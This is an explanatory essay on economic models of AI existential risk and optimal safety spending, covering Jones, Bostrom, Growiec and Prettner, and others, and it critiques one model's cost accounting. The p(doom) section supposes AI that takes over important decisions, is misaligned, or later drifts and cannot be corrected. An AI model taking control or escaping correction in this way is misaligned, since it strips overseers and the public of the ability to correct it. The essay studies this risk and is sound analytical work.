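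Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument about superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing its development to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", meaning old age and disease. If someone with 40 years left could instead live another 400, accepting any risk of death below 90% would raise their life expectancy. His analysis covers only people who already exist, and he warns that other factors matter to the overall decision.

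Both arguments are weaker if people can get the benefits more safely. In the table, the alternative to AI is a death rate that stays at 1% forever, but people could also delay AI. At that rate, about 10% of those alive today would die during a ten-year delay. A delay that reduced the risk of extinction by more than about ten percentage points would be better even for people who cared only about their own survival. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk is still falling. Narrow medical AI, an option he raises in his August 2025 slides, might also provide many of the extra years of life without the most dangerous abilities.

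### Putting a price on a 1% risk

In the second model, companies will build advanced AI anyway, and the question is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life, the figure governments use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. US agencies use about $10 million. If 100 people each face a 1% risk of death, one will die on average, so removing the risk is worth $10 million to the group, or $100,000 per person.

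That is more than a year's income, since US economic output (GDP) is about $85,000 per person. But the $10 million covers the rest of someone's life, perhaps 40 years, so it makes sense to spread the payment out. Over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, about 6% of income. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

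This calculation assumes that money can remove the whole risk. The full model allows for the possibility that it can't:

risk after spending = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^*k*]

The starting risk is δ₀. Spending could remove at most a share φ of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate a share ξ of the removable part. The number of years' GDP spent is *k*. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% over the next decade and φ and ξ are both a half, so spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

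Even when safety research is this expensive, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. Jones assigned no value to future generations in any of these calculations.

A third of the simulations recommended spending nothing. That happens, roughly, when

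ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

where *T* is the number of years of spending and *W* is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6, and if the starting risk were 0.1%, it would be 0.3. The answer is then zero, because the first dollar does the most good in this model, and if that one isn't worth spending, no later one is.

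### A problem with the 8% average

The baseline recommendation, spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years, fails a simple cost-benefit check. It costs about $134,000 a person and reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption in the cost.

If both sides of the condition above cover the same ten years, *T* drops out. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so optimal spending in the model would be zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if the starting risk were at least around 3%. The 8.1% average has the same problem and is probably much too high.

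The case for spending 1% of GDP a year therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk. That spending would cost about $8,500 a person over a decade. The benefit is about $3,400 a person if the risk is 1%, but about $17,000 if it is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Smaller sums are easier to defend. In his slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. That is about $300 for each American, so a year's spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.003 percentage points. The baseline formula predicts less than half that reduction, but it assumes that about $29 trillion reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. The first $100 billion could achieve more per dollar if it went to the most promising research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites estimates that the world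 spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, though the total must be much higher now.

### A stricter answer from Growiec and Prettner

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Their formula for the chance of catastrophe is

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The first two probabilities are that such AI arrives and that it takes over important decisions. The third is that it is misaligned from the start, and the fourth is that it starts out well aligned but later goes wrong and can't be corrected. For example, if *p*₁ is 80%, *p*₂ is 50% and the other two are each 30%, the total risk is about 20%, and two-fifths of that comes from AI that was well aligned at first. Jones's model leaves out this delayed danger because it treats AI as a one-time gamble.

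Suppose AI would raise growth to 30% a year. By Growiec and Prettner's calculations, a 45% chance of immediate extinction would be acceptable with log utility and a 3% discount rate. With γ at 2, the acceptable chance falls to about one in 100,000, thousands of times lower than the 5% to 7% in Jones's model.

Most of that gap comes from how highly they assume people value their lives. Their results imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. When γ is 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6 years. People who valued their lives that highly would hardly ever get into a car, so the one-in-100,000 figure isn't a realistic guide.

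Growiec and Prettner also find that, even with log utility, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This figure assumes an economy growing by 30% a year, where living on an eighth of normal consumption puts people only about seven years behind, so it isn't an estimate of what a government should spend today.

### Who takes the gamble?

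All these models assume that one representative person chooses for everyone, but people with different incomes should accept different levels of risk. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a risk of up to 4% a year, and someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. A poor country could therefore reasonably want faster AI development than a rich one, even if both agreed about the danger. In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) raises the related question of whether spending to reduce existential risk is fair to people who are poor now.

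In practice, a few company leaders may decide whether to go ahead. Growiec and Prettner suspect that these leaders, who became successful by taking risks, are less cautious than most people, and that competition pushes them to proceed despite the danger. A 5% risk limit that suited the average person wouldn't restrain them unless a government enforced it.

Governments may not pay, either. In *Existential AI risk*, a published reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) looks at US spending on preventing asteroid impacts. By her rough calculation, the spending makes sense only if an American life is worth about $750,000, a tenth of the figure Jones's model would use. Yet only 9% of Americans surveyed in 2023 opposed asteroid defense. One explanation for the low spending is that protecting the planet benefits every country, so each is tempted to let others pay. The temptation is stronger with AI, because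 a country that doesn't slow down also gets the profits.

### The weight of future people

The spending model's baseline is deliberately selfish, giving no weight to future people. When Jones includes as many future people as are alive today, the recommended share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. The cost problem inflates both numbers, but caring about future people clearly strengthens the case for spending.

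The weight given to future generations has a less obvious effect on the decision to build AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as that weight grows, because extinction would prevent an endless series of generations from living. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, even when γ is 3, because all those generations would live longer too. This second result depends on people never finding another way to live longer, which is hard to believe over thousands of years.

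Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, since nobody would be left to recover. His selfish calculation avoids a common objection called "Pascal's mugging", that a tiny chance of losing a vast future can justify almost any expense. A 1% risk to people already alive isn't tiny, and ordinary safety rules deal with smaller risks.

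People who believe in the danger may still do little about it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the risk of extinction makes people impatient. If the risk is 1% a year, there is a 61% chance that anyone will be around to enjoy a benefit 50 years from now, and at 3% a year the chance falls to 22%. Long-term investments, including those in safety, then look less attractive. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe a measure will reduce the risk, which is the case that matters most for AI safety.

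### Guessed probabilities and unknown prices

With so little evidence about the risk, the answer depends largely on which probability is chosen. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggests that people might prefer to plan for the worst estimate they find credible. Someone who thought the risk was between 0.1% and 20% would then act as if it were 20%. This rule is cautious, but it gives the most influence to whoever offers the highest credible estimate. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a different objection, pointing out that such models assume misaligned superintelligence will harm people without considering whether it would have reasons to help them.

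Like the expert panel's survey, Jones's models count only deaths, so a future in which people lived comfortably but had lost all say over it would count as a success.

The effect of safety spending is even harder to estimate than the risk. A reader of the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* ("ooms" are factors of ten) objected that many people working on AI safety think others in the field have made the danger worse. Lashkari also doubts that spending on safety can be separated from slowing AI down, since most proposals would do some of both. If so, making AI safer also means losing some growth and delaying cures, and Jones's two decisions have to be made together.

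In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from customers to safety research during an 18-month rush toward superhuman AI. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Giving up two months of one company's services therefore removes about a third or more of the risk, whereas in Jones's baseline, spending a year of the whole country's output removes only a quarter. Both results rest on assumptions, because nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk.
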